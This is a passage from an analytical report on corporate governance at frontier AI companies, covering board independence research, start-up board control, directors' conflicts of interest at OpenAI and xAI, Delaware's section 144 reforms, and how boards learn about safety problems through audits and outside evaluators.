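- coming from the same region of the United States, or the same foreign country
- studying the same academic discipline
- working in the same industry

Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards in their sample had a majority of independent directors by the usual definition, but only 62% did when directors with social ties to the chief executive were excluded. The boards that met this stricter test paid their chief executives less, and both pay and dismissal depended more on performance.

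These ties are much weaker than friendship, and two people who both studied economics may never have met, so it is a little surprising that the ties mattered at all. One explanation is that people more easily trust those who resemble them. Another is that powerful chief executives choose similar directors and also negotiate higher pay, in which case the ties are a result of that power. In *It pays to have friends*, socially linked directors became more common the longer a chief executive stayed, which fits both explanations.

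Rules on formal independence may encourage companies to appoint friendly outsiders. Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that companies responded to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by replacing insiders with socially connected outside directors.

Chief executives can also respond to independence rules by changing their management teams. Kim and Lu, in *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, found that chief executives affected by the new listing rules filled more senior jobs with people they had hired, promoted or previously worked with. This could matter a great deal at an AI company. At OpenAI, the case against Altman came largely from two senior colleagues, Murati and Sutskever, and a more loyal team might never have brought it to the board.

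### Large boards and small boards

The best-known evidence for small boards is a 1996 study by the economist David Yermack of 452 large American industrial companies from 1984 to 1991. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, meaning that investors valued them more highly relative to their assets. Their chief executives also faced a stronger threat of dismissal for poor performance. A common explanation is that directors on a large board leave the work to one another and hesitate to criticise the chief executive in front of so many people.

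Coles, Daniel and Naveen questioned this in 2008, using data from 1992 to 2001. They found that companies with very small or very large boards had the highest values. Simple businesses seemed to do better with small boards, and large, diversified or heavily indebted ones with more directors, mainly because of the additional outsiders. They also found some evidence that companies that spend heavily on research do better with more insiders.

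The 2008 study is more persuasive because it explains why a small board might suit one company and not another. But neither study covers companies that had to change the size of their boards, so reverse causation remains a problem. For example, a company that buys a rival may give seats to some of the rival's directors, and its board then grows because the business did. The 2014 co-option study found no significant connection between board size and either forced departures or how strongly dismissals depended on returns. This weakens the claim that small boards are stricter.

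A frontier AI company is complex and does a lot of research, so the 2008 findings support having both more outsiders and more insiders on its board. They offer little basis for preferring OpenAI's board of eleven to Anthropic's board of seven.

### How control moves in start-ups

Almost all of this research concerns listed companies. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, instead studied 7,780 American start-ups with venture capital funding between 2002 and 2017. They combined regulatory filings with commercial databases to classify each director as an executive, an investor or independent. The average board had 4.5 members, and about half of the boards they observed had an independent director, although no law required one.

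After the first round of venture funding, executives controlled 48% of the boards and investors 20%. In most of the remaining 32%, neither group had a majority, so an independent director could decide disputes between them. This shared control was the most common arrangement after the second round, when a typical board had two executives, two investors and one independent director. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of the boards. When executives lost control, it usually passed to a shared board first and to investors later.

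Independent directors on these shared boards mediate more than they monitor. Suppose investors want to sell the company for $200 million and the founders want to keep building it. If either side controlled the board, it could impose its preference. An independent director with the deciding vote can look for a compromise or pick the better option. Even before a dispute arises, this protection makes founders more willing to commit years of work and investors more willing to commit money.

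If independent directors serve to mediate, they should be more common where the two sides expect to clash. Ewens and Malenko tested this by looking at investors who had often replaced chief executives at their other companies. When at least one such investor took part in the first round, an independent director was 19% more likely to hold the deciding vote. This arrangement was less likely when the investor had previously backed a company led by the same founder or chief executive. Independent directors who joined later tended to have more experience as executives and on listed companies' boards, which suggests that companies then wanted them more for advice.

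Investor control of start-up boards also became less common over time. After the second funding round, investors controlled about 60% of boards at start-ups first funded in 2003, but only about 25% at those first funded in 2013. Cloud computing was probably one cause, because it let internet start-ups rent servers instead of buying them, so they needed less capital. Investor control fell more in the industries that benefited most from cloud computing.

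Investors have little say over who sits on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, even though frontier AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, which by this reasoning should give their investors a lot of control. Bargaining power may explain this, since Ewens and Malenko found that founders keep control more often where investors have plenty of money to spend. When many investors compete to fund the same few companies, they may accept weak rights.

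The start-up study relied on filings that many start-ups never submit, and its data end in 2017, before the AI boom. It also treats all investors as having the same interests, which is doubtful at an AI company whose investors include both venture funds and suppliers of computing power.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

The largest gap is in what the studies measure. They judge boards by profits, market value and executives' pay, or by whether boards dismiss chief executives after poor financial results. A mission-driven board may need to act even when financial results are excellent. If a study like Guo and Masulis's had included OpenAI, it would have counted Altman's removal as a forced departure at a thriving company, and so as a sign that the board was not responding to performance.

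Duchin and colleagues' finding about how hard it is for outsiders to get information seems relevant, since outsiders find it hard to judge how safe a new AI model is. But the number of financial analysts following a company is a poor guide to that difficulty. Alphabet would be easy for outsiders to understand by this measure, yet the dozens of analysts who may follow it can predict its profits accurately without knowing how carefully Google DeepMind tests its models. The general lesson still seems likely to apply to safety decisions: outside directors can do harm if they know too little.

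The studies are less useful for companies that one person controls, such as Meta and SpaceX, because the listing rules exempt them from needing an independent majority. Co-option is also hard to interpret at a company whose founder has always been chief executive, because every outside director joined later. At Anthropic, the measure counts a director the founders picked the same way as one the trust elected. At OpenAI, nearly every current director counts as co-opted, including those who joined in the settlement that followed Altman's dismissal.

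The start-up research also shows that an independent director with the deciding vote has power only when founders and investors disagree. If both groups want to release a risky model, a board with two directors from each group and one independent director can approve it by four votes to one. Protecting the mission would require a majority of directors who are independent of both groups, or a separate right to block the release.

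The finding most likely to apply to frontier AI companies is that control of nominations affects how willing directors are to act against a chief executive. It does not depend on the company's purpose, and Guo and Masulis found it even where the board already had an independent majority. The size of the effect at an AI company is unknown.

A closer test for AI companies would measure whether boards become more likely to delay a model when its safety tests go badly, much as one can measure whether dismissals become more likely after poor returns. Because there are only a handful of these companies, researchers would need data on many release decisions from each, including the test results that directors saw before deciding.

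## Conflicts of interest and how boards handle them

A director willing to dismiss the chief executive may still have a conflict of interest over a particular contract. Such conflicts are common at AI companies, whose founders and directors often invested in other technology firms long before those firms became suppliers, customers or rivals.

A director can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. For example, a director who owns shares in a chipmaker may vote to buy its chips because they are the best available. But colleagues cannot easily tell whether the shares influenced the vote, and the director may not know either. Boards therefore try to give the decision to someone else.

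### Four kinds of conflict

| Kind | Example | How it could bias a decision |
|---|---|---|
| A personal stake in a counterparty | Altman owns about a third of Helion, a possible supplier of power to OpenAI | A good deal for Helion makes Altman richer |
| A duty to another organisation | Altman is also a director of Merge Labs, a start-up that OpenAI backs | He owes loyalty to both sides of any deal, even though he owns no shares in Merge Labs |
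| A close personal tie | Shivon Zilis had children with Elon Musk while she was an OpenAI director | She might favour Musk or pass him information |
| An investor's representative on the board | A venture capital partner sits on the board of a company that the fund partly owns | The fund may want an early sale so that it can repay its own investors |

Some conflicts are easier to end than others. Altman could sell his Helion shares and resign from Merge Labs' board, but nobody can end a family tie to comply with company policy. The directors who sit on the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its commercial company have conflicting duties for as long as they hold both seats.

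An investor with a board seat has an interest in almost every major decision, so recusing its representative each time would defeat the purpose of the seat. Boards usually require recusal only for the investor's own deals with the company. The special committee in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* dealt with a conflict of this kind.

### Altman's outside investments

During *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) puts their total value at more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The largest were about $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs.

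Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. Altman chaired its board from 2015 until March 2026. He testified that he asked OpenAI's directors in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and that he vouched for the deal. According to GeekWire, a 2024 agreement gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy Helion's power in the future, but OpenAI has never bought any.

Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, and Altman's stake at more than $10 billion. OpenAI declined to invest but obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Helion has since cited that contract to prospective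 investors, so OpenAI can raise the value of Altman's stake without paying for any electricity.

Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" in the 2024 deal and did not sign it. When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026, *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*). When Altman left Helion's board, he said he would stay out of negotiations because he still had a financial interest (Outlook Business, *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*).

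OpenAI's refusal to invest is fairly good evidence that people there could say no to Altman. However, recusal normally means staying out of the discussion as well as the vote. Altman had proposed the deal himself, so staff knew what he wanted before they assessed it. Some employees doubted Helion's technology, and some avoided the internal channel for discussing the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

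The Reddit deal raises a different problem because Altman took part in the negotiations. In May 2024 OpenAI signed a $200 million agreement to use Reddit's data. Altman's Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit listed earlier that year. He said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context, and that the board would approve any final terms. This was disclosure followed by board approval, although he called it "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Such an arrangement can be sensible when the conflicted person knows the most, provided someone without a conflict checks the terms carefully.

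Gwern lists a 2023 news report by Dave that OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million of chips from a start-up backed by Altman.

### Cerebras and the size of a stake

OpenAI announced a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras in January 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) valued it at more than $10 billion for 750 megawatts of computing power. Gardizy and Pau's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* later put the spending at more than $20 billion over three years. OpenAI would also receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price.

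Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras' website lists Altman, Greg Brockman, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever as investors. The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* reports that when Cerebras went public in May 2026, Altman owned about 89,000 shares, worth $16 million, and Brockman about 77,000, worth $14 million. Altman's shares had been worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. The contract probably contributed to this fivefold rise, but investors were eager to buy shares in chipmakers anyway.

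The size of a conflict depends on what else the person owns. Suppose OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, and OpenAI's value fell and the supplier's rose by that amount.

| Person and supplier | Share of the supplier | Gain through the supplier | Loss through OpenAI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, Cerebras | 0.04% | $0.4 million | $35 million |
| Altman, Cerebras | 0.05% | $0.5 million | Little or none |
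| Altman, Helion | About a third | About $330 million | Little or none |

Brockman would lose far more than he gained, because his stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion. Altman has no direct shares in OpenAI to offset his other interests, which makes his conflicts worse, though people sometimes treat it as a sign that he is disinterested. He has also borrowed against his start-up shares, which gives him another reason to care about their price. Still, $0.5 million is trivial for someone with a fortune of about $4 billion, so Helion deserves much more of a board's attention than Cerebras.

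OpenAI has its own reason to want Cerebras to succeed. *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* (Weinberg) reports that OpenAI was about to own roughly 3% of Cerebras when Altman appeared in a video promoting Cerebras's share sale. Altman could therefore have been serving both OpenAI's interests and his own. This overlap is common in such deals and makes motives hard to separate.

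### Zilis and Hoffman

Zilis sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023 and had worked for two of Musk's companies, Tesla and Neuralink. In 2021 she gave birth to twins after accepting Musk's offer to donate sperm. *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the two had agreed to keep the paternity confidential and that she did not tell the board. The paternity became public when Business Insider obtained sealed court documents.

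Other directors then wanted to remove Zilis, but Brockman testified that he and Altman voted to let her stay. "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," he said. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to a 2018 message, sent before she was a director, in which she asked Musk whether to stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". Zilis answered "Certainly not" when asked whether passing information to Musk was part of her job while she was on the board.

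Her votes do not suggest that she followed Musk's wishes. She approved multibillion-dollar deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, although she said she had come to share his concern that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. She also had a good reason to keep her children's father secret, since being connected to Musk carries security risks. But she could have told the board that she had a close personal tie to Musk without mentioning the children. Because she did not, the other directors could not decide which discussions she should miss.

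In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of Altman's family office, then worth $10 million. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) quotes an email in which the head of Musk's family office predicted that this would give Brockman "greater allegiance" to Altman. Brockman later chaired the board responsible for overseeing Altman. Asked whether he was loyal to Altman, he said, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

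Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board citing his investments, which included Inflection AI, a chatbot developer he had co-founded. He had also been a director of Microsoft throughout his time on OpenAI's board, so he owed duties to both companies while they negotiated billions of dollars of investment. His resignation ended the conflict, but OpenAI lost an experienced director shortly before its crisis. Bret Taylor instead relied on recusal, which works only if overlaps remain rare. He stayed on OpenAI's board when he launched his start-up, Sierra, and promised to recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap" (Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*).

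### Microsoft's observer

After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its board. An observer can attend meetings and read the board's papers but usually owes the company no fiduciary duty, only whatever a contract requires. Microsoft could therefore learn about trouble early, which it had not done before Altman's dismissal, without owing OpenAI a director's duty of loyalty.

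The drawback is that Microsoft also competes and negotiates with OpenAI. A board can ask an observer to leave before it discusses such matters, but only if someone notices the conflict in time. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the two companies' relationship. It said that the new board had made significant progress. OpenAI then decided to have no observers.

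Microsoft still had influence as an investor and supplier after giving up the seat. The Economic Security Project argues that texts between Altman and Microsoft executives raise serious questions about whether Microsoft picked OpenAI's board. The texts show that Microsoft had a say during the 2023 crisis, but not that it controls the directors now.

### Musk on both sides of a merger

Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when they merged in February 2026. The reported terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. Musk justified the merger with a plan to put AI data centres in orbit, which would need SpaceX's rockets.

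Musk's financial conflict over the price depends on the difference between his two stakes. Suppose xAI was worth only $150 billion. The combined company would then be worth $1,150 billion, and xAI's shareholders would own $230 billion of it, a gain of $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders. Someone with 50% of xAI and 40% of SpaceX would gain $40 billion through xAI and lose $32 billion through SpaceX. With equal stakes the net gain would be zero, though that person might still want the merger for other reasons, such as rescuing a company that was running out of money.

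Courts examined a similar deal, Tesla's 2016 purchase of the solar company SolarCity, made when Musk owned about 22% of each company. Tesla's board did not form a special committee, and a Delaware judge found that Musk had been more involved in the deal than someone with a conflict of interest should have been. The judge still ruled in 2022 that the price was fair, and the state's Supreme Court agreed the next year, but a special committee might have saved Musk years of litigation.

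SpaceX's shareholders would find it harder to bring such a case, because the company has been incorporated in Texas since 2024. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets a listed company set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of its shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on its behalf. In a company worth $1.25 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $37.5 billion.

### The state of the inquiries

The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May, citing the Helion proposal. It asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies by 22 May, as part of a wider inquiry into whether nonprofits' money inflates the value of start-ups. The committee does not appear to have published any findings.

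Four days later, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before the company goes public. The commission declined to comment. In California, the campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked the attorney general to investigate the Cerebras contract, which it called "evidence of self-dealing". A separate group of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June, but ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reports that their inquiry concerns users' safety.

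Several of the critics may have political or commercial motives. All ten attorneys general are Republicans, and James Comer, who chairs the House committee, supported Musk's work on cutting government spending. Musk runs a rival to OpenAI. After losing his case against OpenAI, he said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). But the figures for Altman's holdings come from a document shown in court, so they do not depend on his critics' motives. They show that he has conflicts, though no inquiry has yet established that OpenAI got a bad deal because of them.

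### One supplier contract, step by step

A board that wants to buy from a company partly owned by its directors can follow five steps: disclosure, recusal, review, comparison with market terms, and a written record. Cerebras lists four of the six members of OpenAI's November 2023 board as investors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and D'Angelo. If they already held their shares and the Cerebras contract had come up then, their recusal would have left only Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley to review it. By the time OpenAI signed the contract, only Altman and D'Angelo of the four were still directors.

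Before negotiations start, everyone involved should disclose what they and their close relatives own in the supplier, what it is worth and when they acquired it. The board relies on them to be honest. According to a press account quoted by the House Oversight Committee, OpenAI's former directors knew so little about Altman's investments that they could not tell how he might benefit from the company's deals. Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, so an annual list would soon be out of date. The company's lawyers could instead check each large supplier against a register of holdings. On a small board where most members own the same shares, directors may also see nothing unusual in owning them.

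The conflicted directors should then recuse themselves from the vote, and ideally also from choosing the supplier and negotiating with it. Their recusal deprives a small board of much of its expertise. In the 2023 example, the chief executive, the president and the chief scientist would have to stay out of a decision about computing power. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing resources, so strict recusal could keep him out of a central part of his job. The employees who negotiate in his place would still report to him.

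The remaining directors review the contract with their own advisers and can reject it. If there are only two, each has an effective veto, and if one resigns, nobody is left to check the other's judgment. Directors who may need a favour later may also be less willing to challenge a colleague. For example, a director whose own company sells to OpenAI may hesitate to ask hard questions about the chief executive's investments if the chief executive's allies will soon review that director's contract.

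To compare terms, the reviewers need competing offers for the same computing power and must value whatever else the supplier provides. OpenAI's warrants cover up to 11% of Cerebras, depending on how much computing power OpenAI buys. The part OpenAI had likely earned shortly after the share sale was worth roughly $1.8 billion at the sale price. Weinberg reports that OpenAI's gain could eventually exceed $5 billion, about a quarter of a $20 billion contract. The comparison is harder when a product has few rivals, as with Cerebras' unusually large chips, and close to impossible for fusion power, which nobody sells yet. Two directors without technical expertise would have to rely on outside consultants or on the staff who want the deal.

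Finally, the board should record who disclosed what, who left the room, which alternatives it considered and why it made its choice. A good record protects honest directors because they can use it later to show their reasons at the time. Small boards often settle matters in phone calls and messages, and fear of lawsuits can make people write less down, as it did with Helion. A lawyer who does not report to a conflicted executive should therefore be responsible for the minutes.

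OpenAI created an audit committee after the 2023 crisis to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. This is a clear improvement on asking whichever directors remain after recusals, but OpenAI has not published details of how the committee works.

### Delaware's 2025 change to section 144

Section 144 of Delaware's corporate law covers deals in which a director, an officer or a controlling shareholder has an interest. Courts often judged such deals by "entire fairness", a test under which defendants usually had to prove that both the price and the process were fair. In March 2025 the state added safe harbours, steps that protect the people who follow them from damages and court orders.

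A deal with a director or officer falls within a safe harbour if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it, knowing the material facts and acting in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. Toner and McCauley would have met that minimum. A deal is also protected if the disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed vote, or if it is proven to have been fair.

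Under Delaware law, a deal with a controlling shareholder escapes the fairness test if either a board committee or a vote of the other shareholders approves it. Only a deal that takes the company private needs both. This rule replaced the one in *In re Match Group* (2024), in which the Delaware Supreme Court required both approvals for any such deal.

The law also presumes that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board finds that the director meets the stock exchange's independence test and is not a party to the deal. Shareholders can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Anthropic's directors can use the presumption now that the company is listed, but OpenAI's cannot unless it lists.

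Supporters argue that the old rules made results hard to predict and encouraged lawsuits over reasonable deals. Companies including Tesla and SpaceX had begun to leave Delaware after a judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025. The safe harbours also give boards a reason to set up proper committees, since doing so now brings reliable protection.

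Opponents, including the Council of Institutional Investors, argue that the law makes it too hard for shareholders to challenge self-dealing. The legislature passed it within about five weeks and applied it to most past deals as well as future ones. A conflicted board can also choose which directors sit on the committee.

The safe harbour for committees seems reasonable when the committee is truly disinterested. The presumption that directors who pass an exchange's independence test are disinterested is harder to defend, because these tests mostly cover ties to the company, and conflicts often come from ties to the other side of the deal. Suppose OpenAI were listed and D'Angelo otherwise met the exchange's test. He would still pass with his shares in Cerebras, so the law would presume him disinterested in the Cerebras contract until a shareholder showed that his stake was material. The shareholder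 might struggle to find out how large the stake was.

California is stricter with nonprofits. EyesOnOpenAI cites section 5233 of the state's corporate code, under which a nonprofit's board can approve a self-dealing transaction only with a majority of all directors in office, not counting the votes of those with an interest. On a board of six with four conflicted members, approval would require four votes but only two would count, so the nonprofit would need approval from the attorney general or a court. The board must also investigate whether it could get a better deal elsewhere. It is unclear whether the section covers contracts signed by OpenAI's for-profit company.

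In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new section 144 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The court rejected a shareholder's arguments that the legislature could not take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies and could not apply the law to earlier deals. It did not have to decide how much evidence overcomes the presumption, a question that will matter more in practice.

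### Directors shared by competitors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The government does not have to prove that the arrangement harmed competition. In 2026, the ban applies when each company has more than about $54 million in capital and retained profits, unless their competing sales are very small. The usual remedy is a resignation. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 while regulators were investigating the two companies' shared directors.

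Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI included a claim under this law, based on Hoffman's seats on the Microsoft and OpenAI boards and on Microsoft's observer on OpenAI's board. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department told the court that companies cannot avoid the ban by appointing an observer instead of a director, and that a resignation does not automatically end a claim. The judge denied Musk a preliminary injunction that March, so the argument about observers remains largely untested.

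The ban does not cover many of the ties that matter in AI. It allows a director to be married to a rival's president, as Holden Karnofsky was when Anthropic was starting up, or to own shares in a rival. Alphabet can own part of Anthropic while competing with it through Google DeepMind, as long as the two companies do not share directors or officers. D'Angelo and Taylor are harder cases because each runs a company whose products overlap with OpenAI's. Whether the ban covers them depends on how much those companies earn from the overlapping products, but both are private and do not have to publish their sales.

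## What a board knows and who tells it

Rules on conflicts of interest only work if directors find out about the conflicts. Likewise, a board can only use its powers over safety effectively if it finds out about safety problems. Directors get much of their information from the chief executive, who may have reasons to withhold some facts.

### Why a stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a mathematical model of a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. Chief executives who share information get better advice, but they also make it easier for the board to control them. Independent directors are tougher monitors, so a chief executive may tell them less. Shareholders can therefore sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

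Suppose a chief executive knows that a new AI model did badly on a safety test. If she tells the directors, their advice is worth 10 points to her and 10 to the company. But they may also delay the release, which would cost her 40 points, because she badly wants to launch on time, and would benefit the company by 30, because it prevents an accident. Directors who hear nothing give no advice and delay nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

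| Board | Chance of a delay once directors know | Chief executive's gain from telling them | What happens | Average benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 10 − 4 = 6 | She tells them | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Firmer | 20% | 10 − 8 = 2 | She tells them | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Strict | 50% | 10 − 20 = −10 | She stays silent | 0 |
| Strict, with another source | 50% | – | They find out anyway | 10 + 15 = 25 |

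The chief executive tells the directors only if the chance of a delay is below 25%. The company gains from a stricter board up to that point, but beyond it the board is useless because she stops informing it. When someone else informs the directors, as in the last row, the strict board is best because it no longer needs the chief executive's cooperation.

The example leaves out any penalty for silence. If the chief executive had a 30% chance of being found out, and would then lose 50 points along with her job, she would lose 15 points on average by staying silent. She would lose only 10 by telling a strict board, so she would tell it. Other sources of information therefore inform the directors and also make it riskier to hide things from them.

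Two more omissions matter in practice. The hypothetical chief executive can only speak or stay silent, whereas a real one can also tell half the truth. The hypothetical one also knows about the problem from the start, but the chief executive of a large company may not.

### Candour at OpenAI

Candour means telling the board what it needs to know without waiting to be asked, so a chief executive can lack candour without saying anything false. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue a chief executive for negotiating a merger without telling his board about a proposal for his pay at the combined company.

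Helen Toner accused Sam Altman of omissions as well as dishonesty. In a video deposition shown to the jury in *Musk v. Altman* on 6 May 2026, she testified that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

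OpenAI directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers had already answered this complaint in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that the company released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. This reasonably explains why executives might not have thought the launch worth reporting to the board, since few people expected ChatGPT to become famous. But it doesn't fully answer Toner, because the board never got the chance to judge the launch's importance for itself.

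The launch also fits poorly with Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive hides things that the board might stop, because Altman seems to have had little reason to fear that the board would stop a research project. A simple rule requiring executives to notify the board before releasing any new public product, however minor they think it is, might have prevented the dispute.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is more serious. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes the accusation in more detail than Ilya Sutskever's memo did. In Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through OpenAI's safety review. Murati then asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who denied saying that. Even if this account is accurate, the model may still have gone through the review. People often confuse the claim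 that Altman misreported a lawyer's view with the claim that OpenAI skipped a safety check.

Altman's denial at the trial, as Ortutay and O'Brien report it, was general: he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

Directors could have settled the question about the review by reading its records. Hagey describes an earlier case in which Altman told the board that three new GPT-4 features had safety approval. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Requests like this take little effort and don't depend on anyone's memory, but a director has to know which document to ask for.

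In 2023 Sutskever and Murati were the "other source" in the table, and the directors acted on what the two told them. But their evidence overlapped heavily, so the directors had come to rely less on Altman by relying more on his deputies.

### Reports, private sessions and talks with staff

Most boards learn about a company through scheduled reports, which have a weakness: the executives who write them choose what to include. For example, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned an ice cream company whose board had no regular process for hearing about food safety, even though tests kept finding listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in the company's plants. Three people died in an outbreak in 2015. The Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue because directors must at least try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks.

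An AI company's board could receive a standing report on safety tests and incidents. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record how many decisions were challenged, how many changed as a result and how long checking took. Executives would find it harder to pick flattering examples if they had to report the same figures every quarter. But a fixed list of figures can miss new kinds of problems.

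In executive sessions, directors meet without the company's executives and can speak more freely about them. The NYSE requires listed companies to hold these sessions regularly. Directors can discover in a session that they share a doubt, but the session doesn't produce new facts. At OpenAI in late 2023, it would have included only Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and excluded Sutskever, who had the most to tell them. Directors can invite executives in one at a time, and should probably invite all the senior ones so that the chief executive can't guess who complained.

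Directors can also talk to staff directly. Hagey writes that as one OpenAI director was leaving a six-hour board meeting, an employee in the hallway mentioned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the required safety approval. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had raised this in the meeting. A board shouldn't have to rely on chance conversations to learn something this important.

Giving employees more regular access to directors also creates problems. The employees who approach directors may have a grievance, and managers lose authority if their staff can bypass them and appeal to the board. A board could reduce the first problem by choosing whom it talks to, for example by meeting five randomly chosen researchers each quarter. Random selection would also protect people who have something awkward to say, because they did not ask for the meeting.

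### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board instead of to executives. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes this team as the third line in a common three-line framework. Product teams are the first line and manage the risks of what they build. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line and support and challenge the product teams. Internal auditors check the work of both groups. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model is safe to release, while the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust the method behind that judgment.

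At an AI company, auditors could examine how staff decide which safety tests to run, and sit in when they discuss the results. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Most frameworks commit the developer to pausing if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause is extremely costly, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people are treating compliance as a formality.

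Schuett acknowledges the drawbacks. Auditors slow things down, perhaps by weeks or months if they find a flawed test that the team has to repeat. Executives often find informal ways to influence them. Few people know both auditing and AI, so companies would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing. Schuett also doubts that anyone can tell what an internal audit team would have changed at OpenAI in 2023. That doubt seems right for the personal disputes, but an auditor could have found out whether GPT-4 Turbo went through its review.

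In a version of the paper updated in 2024, Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit team. Listing on the NYSE may change this, because it requires companies to have an internal audit function within a year of listing. Nasdaq has no such requirement. The NYSE rule alone may do little for safety, since internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance and a company could comply without auditing any safety tests.

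### Advisers, ethics boards and outside evaluators

Boards can hire their own advisers. Federal law already gives the audit committees of listed companies the authority and money to do this, and an AI company's board could likewise hire a specialist to review the company's safety results. The specialist would still need the company's staff to hand over the data. Expert advisers can have the same industry ties as expert directors, and advisers who hope for more work may soften their conclusions.

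An ethics board is a group, usually of outsiders, that advises a company on the social consequences of its products. Its usual weakness is that executives can ignore it. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against a trial of armed drones for the police. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. The ethics board had some influence, but only through its members' resignations. If Axon's directors had received the board's vote and been required to reply in writing, the members would have had a better option than quitting.

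Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit research group, test models or investigate incidents for the companies that build them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Better access makes an evaluator's warnings more accurate, but the company still chooses the evaluator and can end the arrangement, and the findings may never reach the directors. A board could receive the findings directly and require executives to get its approval before ending an evaluator's access.

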